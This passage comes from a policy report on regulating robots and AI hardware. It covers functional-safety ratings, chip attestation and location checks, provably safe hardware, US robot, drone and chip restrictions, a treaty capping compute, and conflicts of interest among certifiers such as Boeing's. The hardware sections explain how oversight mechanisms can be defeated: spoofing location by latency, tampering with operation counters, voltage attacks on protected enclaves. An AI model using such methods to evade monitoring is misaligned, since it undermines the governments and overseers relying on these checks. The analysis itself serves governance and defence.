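| 10^-7 to 10^-6 | PL d | SIL 2 | 200 to 2,000 |
| 10^-8 to 10^-7 | PL e | SIL 3 | 20 to 200 |
| 10^-9 to 10^-8 | No level | SIL 4 | 2 to 20 |

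A dangerous failure does not always injure anyone. If a brake fails on a robot in an empty kitchen, the owner may have it repaired before anybody gets hurt. But the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 generally called for PL d, and at that level protection could still fail up to 2,000 times a year across a fleet this size.

The rating that matters is for the whole protective function, from the sensor to the brake, and the failure rates of its parts add up. Suppose a robot has to stop when someone comes too close. Its sensor has a dangerous failure rate of 3 × 10^-7 per hour, its safety controller 10^-8, and the brake on each joint 4 × 10^-7. Each part meets PL d or better on its own. With one joint, the total is 7.1 × 10^-7, which is still within PL d. If the robot has four joints and every brake must work, the total rises to 1.9 × 10^-6, or PL c. With 20 joints, fewer than many humanoids have, it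 is 8.3 × 10^-6, or PL b. To bring these robots up to PL d, the designer would need better brakes, or backups for them.

The failure rates also concern random hardware faults. The standards deal with software mainly by prescribing how to develop it, as DO-178C does in aviation. IEC 61508 recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults in functions rated SIL 2 or higher.

Learned software can cause harm that better parts cannot prevent. Suppose a robot whose safeguards are all rated PL e mistakes drain cleaner for lemonade and pours a child a glass. The robot touches nobody and exceeds no limit, and its sensors, controller and brakes all work, but none of them was designed to prevent this mistake. The rating describes how reliably a safeguard acts against a hazard that the designer identified. A safety controller can act only on things it can measure, such as speed, force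 and position, so it cannot detect that a drink is poisonous.

Rated parts are still worth requiring, because they limit how hard the robot can hit someone if its software makes a mistake or an intruder takes control. The speed and torque limits that Vermeer and colleagues suggest for some robots would do the same. Showing that a robot acts safely within those limits requires other evidence, such as tests of the complete robot in realistic homes.

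### What a chip can prove

A certificate for an AI chip could establish the chip's identity, its location or whether someone is using it within the terms of a licence, but not whether a model running on it behaves safely. A chip performs much the same arithmetic for a medical chatbot as for a program that writes malware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 methods of controlling AI through hardware by how close they are to practical use. The methods that reveal least about what people do with a chip are generally the closest.

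Identity is the easiest property to prove. The manufacturer puts a unique secret key in each chip. A server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the server verifies the signature. Because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old reply. This procedure, called attestation, provides the check at source that AOG's customers neglected. It works only when the chip has power and a connection, but it is much harder to fake than a label. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests that inspectors use serial numbers for a first check and attestation to confirm the result.

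The time a chip takes to reply also limits how far away it can be. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives t milliseconds after the request, the chip can be no more than 150t kilometres from the server. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is therefore within 1,500 kilometres, too close to be in mainland China. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip is far away, since a congested network also causes delays.

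In practice, signals take indirect routes and travel about a third slower in optical fibre than in a vacuum. A system that estimates distance from ordinary network speeds is more precise, but an owner with an unusually fast private line could make a chip seem closer than it is. Someone who took over the server could falsify the timing. The method can't track a chip during shipping and storage, when it is switched off, or identify the user, who may be renting the chip from another country.

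Avellar and Grunewald estimate that this would cost less than $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Ansari cites the same earlier study for a total cost of less than $1 million over several years. Even the higher estimate is small compared with a large chip maker's profits.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip makers, called a proposed requirement to track chips "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm his account.

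Nvidia's products support Foster. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described an optional software update that would estimate a chip's location from communication delays. Nvidia has since said it will require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can verify location, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách*. This is good evidence that location checks work with cooperative customers, but it doesn't show whether they work against a determined smuggler.

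The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December 2026, but congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that the Act would accept inspections, sworn company statements or location signals. A regulator that accepted sworn statements without checking them would make the same mistake as AOG's customers. The Act would not allow anyone to switch off a chip found in the wrong place. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027, under which owners would need a licence to operate advanced chips and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting.

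### Controlling what people do with chips

That kind of licensing depends on less mature hardware. A chip could count the operations it performs, which would let a regulator check whether a developer had exceeded a compute threshold. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but engineers designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them weak against anyone determined to cheat. Alternatively, a second processor in a sealed case with the AI chip could monitor every instruction and erase its secret keys if someone opened the case.

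Another design spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each of which disables part of the chip unless the circuit receives a fresh licence. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use at most about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Protecting the circuits from an owner who has the chip in a laboratory and plenty of time is harder than fitting them on the chip.

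Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop fully and another four years to become widespread. If work began at the end of 2026, it would come into wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Older chips would still lack it, and by then more countries might make their own chips. An off-switch also gives power to whoever issues the licences. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location checks could serve as a backdoor, which the company denies.

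| Design | What it would establish or enforce | Readiness in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The chip's identity | Built into recent Nvidia data-centre chips | Works only when the chip is on |
| Reply-time measurement | The chip's greatest possible distance from a server | Early deployment | Cannot follow chips in transit or identify users |
| Protected execution | That a stated program ran, such as a safety test | Needs research for regulatory use | Attacks on the protected area; hard to extend to thousands of chips |
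| Operation counting | How much computing the owner has done | Needs research | Existing counters are easy to tamper with |
| Renewable licence | That the chip works only with permission | Needs research | Gives the issuer power over other countries' chips |

Protected execution comes closest to providing evidence about safety. A developer could use it to prove that a particular test had run on a particular model and produced a particular score, without handing over the weights. That would stop a company from inventing results, but it would not show whether the test was a good one.

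### Hardware that runs only proven code

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want hardware to enforce safety. In their proposal, developers first train a neural network to find a good way to do a task. Another AI system then analyzes the network and rewrites what the network learned as ordinary code. People, with help from AI, write a formal specification of exactly what the code must and must not do. AI systems then produce a mathematical proof that the code meets the specification, and the chip runs the code only after checking that the proof is valid.

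This works in principle because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. A checker for Metamath, a language for formal proofs, takes about 300 lines of Python. People could therefore rely on a proof from an AI system they did not trust, since even a superintelligent system cannot prove something false. The scheme would also deal with published weights, which ordinary approval regulation cannot control, because compliant chips would not run a dangerous model even if someone had downloaded it.

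Tegmark and Omohundro call this the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI). They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that if no proof of a system's safety exists, there must be a way to make it unsafe, and a powerful AI may find it. The argument is reasonable for a mathematical description of a computer. But a proof may exist and be too long for anyone to find, so failing to find one does not show that a system is dangerous. A proof about the description also does not cover physical attacks that the description omits.

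Tegmark and Omohundro mention SGX, a protected area inside some Intel processors, as existing technology of the kind they want to build on. Ansari cites it as a warning because researchers have broken it repeatedly. In an attack called Plundervolt, they lowered the processor's voltage until it made calculation errors. Even a provably correct program can give the wrong answer on a chip that miscalculates. Tegmark and Omohundro list secure hardware, reliable sensors and detection of every physically possible form of tampering among their unsolved problems.

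The world outside the chip is even harder to describe. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that a proof would also need accurate data about the starting conditions. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to reject any order without a proof of safety. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, says some such proofs would require the equivalent of a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

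In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described an automated tool that analyzed a network that had learned to add numbers, turned its method into Python, and helped prove that the code would add any numbers correctly. He called it a toy example. Unlike addition, keeping a toddler safe in a kitchen does not yet have an exact definition that code could be proved to meet.

Nobody has converted a frontier language model into ordinary code. Tegmark and Omohundro expect the converted code to run as well as the original, because they think the advantage of neural networks lies in learning. Until someone demonstrates such a conversion, a rule that chips may run only proven code would in effect ban every current frontier model. AI systems have become much better at writing formal proofs since 2023, so the remaining obstacles are mainly converting the models, specifying what to prove and accounting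 for the physical world.

The method is much more promising for small programs with exact requirements. Programmers have proved the correctness of seL4, the core of an operating system, though it took enormous effort. The software that checks a chip's licence would be a good candidate, as would the part of a robot's safety controller that limits a joint's speed. A proof could show that the controller always sends a stop command when the joint's measured speed exceeds the limit. The robot would still need a reliable speed sensor and a brake to stop the joint.

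## Restricting the supply of capable robots and AI chips

Supply restrictions limit who can get a part or a whole machine, while certification shows that a part meets a standard but still lets anyone buy it. The United States already bars new models of most foreign-made mobile robots from its market and restricts which countries can buy its best AI chips. Researchers have proposed much tighter limits on both.

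### The combination that worries RAND

Vermeer and colleagues are most concerned about robots that combine mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing to run an AI model with general human-level abilities. A robot vacuum can't open a door, and a factory arm that can use tools can't leave the building. A hijacked robot with all three capabilities could do many kinds of damage and might keep operating after someone cut its network connection.

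Computers sold for robots already have enough memory to hold a large AI model. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, which went on sale in August 2025, has 128 gigabytes. A model with 200 billion weights would fit, since it takes up 100 gigabytes at half a byte per weight. The model might run slowly, and no model of that size has shown general human-level ability. But a strict limit on onboard computing would affect products that robot makers already buy.

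The main remedy is to give each robot only the capabilities its job requires and make the manufacturer justify any others. A delivery robot may not need hands, and a robot that folds laundry may not need legs. Applied consistently, this principle counts against humanoids in general, because their selling point is that one machine can do many jobs. Vermeer and colleagues accept this and favour more specialised designs. They would also limit speed, range of motion and torque for some uses, so that, for example, a care robot could not grip an elderly person hard enough to hurt them.

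One proposal would allow software updates only by cable, at an authorised charging station, while the robot is at rest. This would stop a passer-by from reprogramming a robot wirelessly and prevent a robot from receiving a faulty update while, for example, carrying someone downstairs. It would not stop an attacker who had broken into the manufacturer's update server, since the charging stations would then deliver the malicious software. Sending each update to a small part of the fleet first would limit the damage.

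The proposals on radio links are in tension. Vermeer and colleagues would ban robots from receiving wireless signals except from authorised sources, but they also want receivers through which people could steer a malfunctioning robot, keep it away from places such as oil refineries, or order it to shut down. When a robot is shutting down, its first priority should be avoiding people and its second avoiding critical infrastructure, and it should then go somewhere safe to wait for repair. Each receiver gives an attacker another way in, and a forged shutdown order could stop every robot in a hospital at once. The commands would need strong encryption, and someone would have to manage the keys.

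Other restrictions depend on where a robot is used or which features it combines. A cleaning robot could work in most homes and offices but not in a military command centre or the Oval Office. Vermeer and colleagues would ban the sale of armed robots with general human-level AI for any civilian use. For unarmed robots with all three features, they propose bans in some sensitive settings or careful regulation, rather than a general ban.

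They doubt that such rules would be easy to enforce. Malicious builders would ignore a ban, and legitimate companies might follow its wording while defeating its purpose. For instance, a manufacturer could sell a robot with a modest computer and an expansion slot that lets the customer add more computing power. The paper doesn't estimate how much any restriction would cost or how far it would reduce the risk, so it gives legislators little help in choosing between restrictions.

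### The US bar on foreign-made robots

Vermeer and colleagues also argue that the danger would grow if Chinese companies became the main suppliers of robots to the United States. The US government has acted on foreign supply first. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security. According to the FCC's notice (2026), the agencies behind the decision feared that hostile actors could commandeer the robots remotely or use them to spy on Americans.

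Most electronic devices need authorisation from the FCC, which regulates radio equipment, before anyone can import, market or sell them in the United States. Equipment on the Covered List can't be authorised, so a system meant to prevent radio interference has become a way to keep products out of the country. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), the commission cannot add equipment to the list on its own initiative and must follow the findings of the national security agencies.

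The definition has four parts, which the law firm Sidley describes in *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). The machine must:

- move over the ground;
- operate at a distance from a human operator;
- weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any dock;
- contain a sensor, a data connection of at least 200 kilobits a second, and controlling software, which can include AI model weights on the robot or on a remote server.

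Drones, connected cars, medical devices and fixed factory arms fall outside the definition.

This definition doesn't require a robot to have hands or a powerful computer, so it covers robot vacuums and lawn mowers, as K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) points out. Vermeer and colleagues use a hacked Roomba as an example of a robot that could do relatively little harm. The agencies were also worried about spying, and cited a flaw discovered in 2026 that exposed camera feeds and floor plans from thousands of household robots.

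A robot counts as "foreign-produced" here unless it is made in an American factory and American components make up more than 65% of the cost of all its components. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. Suppose a company in Ohio builds a robot from $12,000 of American parts and $8,000 of gears and motors from Japan and Germany. The American share is 60%, so the robot is foreign-produced. If the company instead uses $14,000 of American parts and $6,000 of cameras, a radio and a main computer from China, the share is 70% and the robot is domestic, at least until 2029.

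That second robot seems the greater security risk. A separate rule, in force since October 2026, would apply to it if its parts included certain chips from companies on the Covered List, such as Huawei. The FCC has already used this rule to bar two products, according to Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026).

The listing applies only to new models. Shops can still sell robots that the FCC had already authorised, and owners can keep using them, even if they have security flaws like those researchers found in Unitree's humanoids. Federal agencies can also still buy foreign robots. The American Security Robotics Act, which Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Schumer introduced in March 2026, would stop agencies from buying or operating ground robots made by companies from China and other adversary countries.

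The FCC nearly made existing robots less safe, because its rules from December 2025 barred manufacturers from changing a product once it was on the list, even to install a security patch. On the day of the listing, the FCC waived this rule until at least January 2029 for software updates that protect consumers. Hardware changes still need a separate waiver, and the FCC granted the first such waiver for a robot in late 2026.

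### What the Pentagon approves

A manufacturer can avoid the ban by getting conditional approval from the Pentagon. The manufacturer must disclose its owners and suppliers, say where it designed the robot and its software, and submit a plan to move production to the United States, including how many people it will hire, how much it will invest and how many square feet of factory space it will add. Applications close on 1 January 2028.

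The first two approvals, in September 2026, went to Husqvarna of Sweden for robotic lawn mowers and ANSCER Robotics of India for warehouse robots, according to the law firm Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers*. By late October there were five more, including a floor-cleaning robot from Matic in California and a whole class of automated vehicles from T-Robotics in South Korea, according to Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026). None of the seven companies is Chinese. Dreid (2026), in *FCC Adds Exemptions To Drone, Router, Robotics Bans*, reported further exemptions in November.

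Approval takes 24 days on average across robots, drones, routers and power inverters, down from 40. The FCC says the 71 companies approved so far have promised $4.4 billion of investment and 4,700 American jobs, according to Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List* (2026). These figures measure the listing's success as industrial policy, which some supporters openly value. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the listing mainly a security measure but welcomes the protected market it creates for American robot makers.

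The listing does not require anyone to test how a robot behaves. If a company made the same humanoid in two factories, with American parts in Texas and Chinese parts in Shenzhen, the FCC could authorise the Texas version but would have to refuse the Shenzhen version without an exemption. The company would not have to show, for either version, how hard the robot hits people, whether it falls on them or whether an intruder can take control of it. The Pentagon does consider national security risks before granting an exemption, but approval also depends on the company keeping its promises about American production, whereas an aircraft keeps its type certificate even if the manufacturer hires fewer people than planned.

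Where a robot is made has some effect on the risk of the mass hijacking that Vermeer and colleagues fear. A government can order a company within its reach to send out a hostile update, and the listing reduces that risk for new models. But the listing starts by treating a Swedish lawn mower the same as a Chinese humanoid, and it does not protect American robots from hackers.

### What happened after the drone listing

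The FCC had taken similar action against foreign-made drones in December 2025. That listing also covers critical components, of which the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) names eight kinds:

- data transmission devices;
- communications systems;
- flight controllers;
- ground control stations and other controllers;
- navigation systems;
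- sensors and cameras;
- batteries and their management systems;
- motors.

The drone listing covers only parts designed primarily for drones, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, so it may not cover a general-purpose camera. The robot listing doesn't list individual parts, and an importer can bring in a foreign actuator or battery by itself. Foreign parts in a robot count only by their share of its cost, so a radio counts the same as a gearbox of equal cost. The drone listing is more precise about parts that could transmit data or take control of the machine. But it also includes motors, a much less obvious route for spying, because the government wants American companies to make them.

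The drone rules have more exemptions, which cover toys, drones on a Pentagon list of cleared models and, until 2028, drones that meet the American-content test. By 21 July 2026 another 15 companies had received individual approvals, according to an FCC notice (2026). These approvals were due to expire at the end of the year, but the Pentagon has extended them for as long as each company follows its production plan.

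There is little evidence of how the drone listing has affected prices and availability, and nobody seems to have published a comparison of prices before and after it. In January 2026, DroneXL (2026) reported that experts interviewed by NBC expected higher prices and thought the United States would need two or three years to have "quite a few manufacturers." One of them, who runs a component company, said that the country made no drone components at all. A survey covered by DRONELIFE (2026) the same month documented disruption among small drone businesses, but it came only weeks after the listing.

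An estimated 80% to 90% of the American police agencies that fly drones use models from DJI, a Chinese company, according to KJZZ's *U.S. restrictions on Chinese drones are hurting cash-strapped police departments* (2026). A sheriff's office in New Jersey pays about $29,400 for the DJI drone and accessories that one deputy carries. After the listing, the administration announced tariffs of 15% to 100% on some foreign drones, so even a clear rise in prices would be hard to attribute to the listing. Any shortage would also appear gradually, because older models remain legal. In July the FCC proposed stopping imports of previously authorised drones from nine companies (Rupprecht Law, 2026), which would have a faster effect.

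Robots may face the same combination. In October 2026 President Trump ordered trade negotiations on robots and their components and said he might impose tariffs or quotas later, according to Steptoe's *Robotics Proclamation Adds Urgency To FCC Conditional Approval Planning* (2026).

### Export controls on AI chips

The main restriction on AI hardware limits who may buy it abroad. Since October 2022, American companies have needed an export licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, and the rules also apply to foreign factories that use American technology. Separate controls restrict sales of chipmaking machines.

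The Commerce Department scores each chip by its total processing performance, which is how many trillions of operations it can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. Data-centre chips that score 4,800 or more need a licence. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for China, including the H20, which scores about 2,400 but has fast memory that makes it good at running models. Vermeer and colleagues expect robot makers to design to the letter of the rule in the same way.

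The US government has since changed its policy more than once. It restricted the H20 in April 2025 and allowed sales again that summer. The Commerce Department had been refusing almost all export applications for stronger chips, but in January 2026 it began to review applications case by case for chips with a processing score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below a set limit. This made the H200, which has the same processing score as the H100, eligible for review. An independent American laboratory must confirm each chip's specifications, and exports of a model to China may not exceed half the volume sold in the United States.

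Congress, by contrast, was moving towards tighter controls in December with the Chip Security Act, which would require checks on where exported chips are. Smuggling weakens the present controls, and so does renting, because a Chinese company can use chips in a foreign data centre without importing any. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to let the government control such remote access.

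Export controls have probably slowed Chinese developers without stopping them. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the chip embargo was a bigger problem for him than money, yet a few months later his company released a model nearly as good as the leading American ones. The controls were designed to preserve a military and technological lead, and an American company can still buy 100,000 chips without telling anyone what it will train or how it will test the result.

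| Restriction | What it limits | What decides whether it applies | Who can grant permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone listing, December 2025 | New foreign drones and their critical components | Place of production | Pentagon or Department of Homeland Security |
| Robot listing, July 2026 | New foreign ground robots | Place of manufacture and American share of component costs | Pentagon |
| Chip export controls, since 2022 | Sales of advanced chips to China and some other countries | Chip performance and destination | Commerce Department |

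### A treaty to cap computing clusters

A group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the race to build AI smarter than people, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would control chips for safety reasons. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility open to international monitoring. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require monitoring of those between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also track new chips from the factory onward.

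The two limits work together. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 16 of them do 6.4 × 10^15. A hidden cluster just within the size limit would take 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and about five years to reach 10^24. Someone with 60 such clusters could reach 10^24 in a month if they could link them over the internet without losing much speed. Their nearly 1,000 chips would cost almost $30 million at 2024 prices, but the clusters would be easier to hide than a single large data centre.

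The cap on training is a hundredth of the threshold in *Certified Safe* and roughly a twentieth of what outside researchers think OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022, so a world that adopted the treaty would have no new frontier models to certify. Better algorithms would weaken the cap over time. If the compute needed for a given performance kept falling by two-thirds each year, after five years a run of 10^24 operations would match one that takes 2.4 × 10^26 today. The draft therefore also restricts some AI research, but research is harder to monitor than chips, and scientists would strongly object to the restrictions.

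A country that joined would give up a valuable technology on the assumption that its rivals were doing the same, so the plan needs the United States and China at a minimum. A register of large clusters without the cap would be a more modest start. It would show governments where most of the world's AI computing is and would also help with ordinary approval regulation.

### Where supply can be squeezed

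Any limit on chips is easier to enforce because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. It depends on lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build, and ASML has never been able to ship them to China. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply almost all the high-speed memory. The United States and its allies could therefore restrict supply for some years, although Chinese manufacturers are making increasingly good chips with older machines.

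Western countries don't control an equivalent chokepoint for robots. Precision gears used to come close, because two Japanese companies, Harmonic Drive Systems and Nabtesco, long dominated the market for the compact gears in robot joints. Chinese companies such as Leaderdrive now sell cheaper alternatives, and many humanoid robot companies design their own actuators. Blocking one supplier would raise costs and cause delays, but manufacturers could usually find or build a replacement.

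Small, powerful joint motors generally use magnets made from the rare-earth metal neodymium, often with some dysprosium or terbium added so that they keep their strength when hot. China makes more than 90% of these magnets. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that the parts for Tesla's Optimus humanoid would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them. This is a rough estimate for a machine not yet in mass production, but it suggests that the FCC's American-content test could be expensive for American companies.

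In April 2025, China responded to American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare-earth metals and the magnets containing them. Its magnet exports in May were about 74% lower than a year earlier. Ford shut a factory in Chicago for a week because it had run out of magnets. Elon Musk said that the shortage had affected production of Optimus, which uses the magnets in its arms, and that China wanted assurances that Tesla would not use them for military purposes. By August, China's magnet exports were higher than a year earlier.

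Musk's remarks are the best-known evidence of the effect on robots, but he did not say how many machines Tesla lost. Car makers bore most of the visible damage, which suggests that restricting magnets to limit dangerous robots would also harm other industries. The same material goes into cars, wind turbines and headphones, and a licensing officer can't tell from a magnet whether the robot it goes into will be safe. A Western government would also need help from China, where most humanoid makers are based, to apply such a limit.

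## Choosing who does the certifying

In the United States, government scientists judge whether new medicines meet the rules. Drug companies pay fees that cover much of the cost, but they can't choose their reviewer or withhold the fee after a refusal. The arrangement depends on the government having enough qualified staff. Before Congress introduced the fees in 1992, reviews often took more than two years.

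The EU leaves many certification decisions to private companies called notified bodies, which governments designate and manufacturers hire. The German company TÜV Rheinland did this work for PIP, a French maker of breast implants. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid the evidence before inspections, which TÜV announced in advance. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants.

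The FAA relies heavily on a third arrangement, delegation to a manufacturer's own employees.

### Why the FAA delegates

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that designees performed more than 90% of the FAA's certification activities. Some designees are individuals, such as the doctors who examine pilots and the engineers who approve drawings. Since 2009 Boeing has held an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which lets a unit inside the company approve designs and issue certificates on the FAA's behalf.

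The FAA lets manufacturers do some of the certifying mainly because of cost and knowledge. Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told the Senate in 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. The people who know most about a new wing usually work for the company that designed it. Most findings are also routine, such as whether a bracket can carry its rated load, and the FAA would gain little by repeating them.

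Before the ODA, Boeing paid its individual designees, but FAA engineers appointed them and dealt with them directly. Under the ODA, Boeing chose the unit's members and its managers supervised them. By the late 2010s the unit had about 1,500 members, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the members who responded perceived possible "undue pressure" on their work.

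### How the 737 MAX passed

The 737 MAX was an update of a 1960s airliner, with larger engines mounted further forward and higher. In some steep manoeuvres the engines tended to push the nose up, so Boeing added a software function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. In the first design, MCAS acted only at high speed, when two kinds of sensor both indicated an extreme manoeuvre. It could move the tail by 0.6 degrees.

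Flight tests in 2016 showed that the aircraft also needed MCAS at low speed. Boeing increased the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the requirement for a second kind of measurement. MCAS now depended on a vane on the side of the nose, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these vanes, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that vane stuck, MCAS could push the nose down, pause when the pilots corrected it, and push again.

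Boeing's engineers rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic, because they assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. Had they rated it catastrophic, they would have had to use both vanes, under the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. The House transportation committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing did not give the FAA the test result.

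The Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the redesign that made MCAS more powerful, but that key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not. The agency had by then delegated approval of the MCAS safety assessment to Boeing, the New York Times reported in 2019.

Boeing also had a commercial reason to say little about MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. In 2013, Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS to people outside the company as an extension of an existing function, because calling it new might mean more certification work and training. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed. The FAA later approved pilot manuals that did not explain MCAS.

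The agency certified the aircraft in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a vane on Lion Air Flight 610 gave readings about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 a similar failure brought down Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 and killed 157. Regulators then grounded the MAX worldwide. The corrected software compares both vanes and normally acts only once per event.

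The damage came from delegating a judgement that was neither routine nor settled, while Boeing controlled what the FAA knew. The judgement concerned a new function whose hazard rating depended on untested assumptions. Delegation alone does not explain the failure, since FAA engineers could have missed the same error, and American airlines had an excellent safety record when designees did most of the certification work. An AI developer that rates the dangers of its own model is in much the same position as Boeing. Its safety staff may have a stronger conflict of interest than Boeing's engineers did, since many own shares whose value depends on the next release.

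### What Congress changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each new member of a manufacturer's unit and assign advisers whom the members can consult directly. Companies must disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS, and supervisors who interfere with a unit member's work face penalties. The rule that most directly addresses the MCAS error bars the FAA from delegating a finding on new or unusual safety-critical features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react.

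Delegation continued, however, and Boeing employees still make findings for the FAA in 2026. An expert panel that the law created reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced, but not eliminated, managers' opportunities to retaliate against unit members. In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years rather than the usual five. The agency had stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft in 2019 and for individual 787s in 2022. In September 2025 it returned part of this power, with FAA inspectors and Boeing staff issuing the certificates in alternate weeks.

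### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The Boeing 737 MAX is a single case that nobody can rerun with different certifiers. The best causal evidence on who should choose and pay an inspector comes from a study of factory pollution in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat.

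Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and sent a report to the regulator. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000, which suggests that many auditors were not taking all the measurements.

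The experiment covered 473 plants. About half stayed under the old system, and the others faced four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to these back-checks earned more, up to 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

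Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and a suspicious number of reported values fell just below it. The changes cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules, so incentives explain the difference better than the honesty of particular auditors.

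About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others, and the dirtiest plants had improved most. An accurate report put those plants at the greatest risk, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for extreme violations.

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so they could not separate the effects of each. They argue that each supports the others. An auditor with a guaranteed fee could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the readings, and back-checks alone would do little if plants could keep hiring lenient firms.

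AI audits are easier to check than factory audits because a stored copy of a model does not change from day to day as a factory's emissions do, so a second team can repeat a test on exactly the same system. But Gujarat had legal limits for each pollutant, whereas an AI auditor often has to judge whether a company's precautions are adequate. There are also few qualified AI auditors, which makes random assignment less useful.

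### Who picks, pays and checks AI auditors

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires frontier-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California's nor New York's frontier law has such a requirement. Illinois will accept compliance with an equivalent federal law only if that law requires audits at least as rigorous.

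The ban on fees tied to results addresses the most obvious form of conflict of interest, but the developer can still choose another auditor next year. The audit provisions set no limit on how long an auditor may serve the same client, though even Gujarat's failed system had one. They also do not require anyone to repeat part of the auditor's work. The developer must publish the report and send it to the state, but may first redact trade secrets and security details.

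The audit's scope is also too narrow. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an annual check of the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the Act. The Act requires a safety framework, but the developer sets the risk thresholds in it. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that a company had followed its procedures even if those procedures underrated a danger, as Boeing's hazard rating did.

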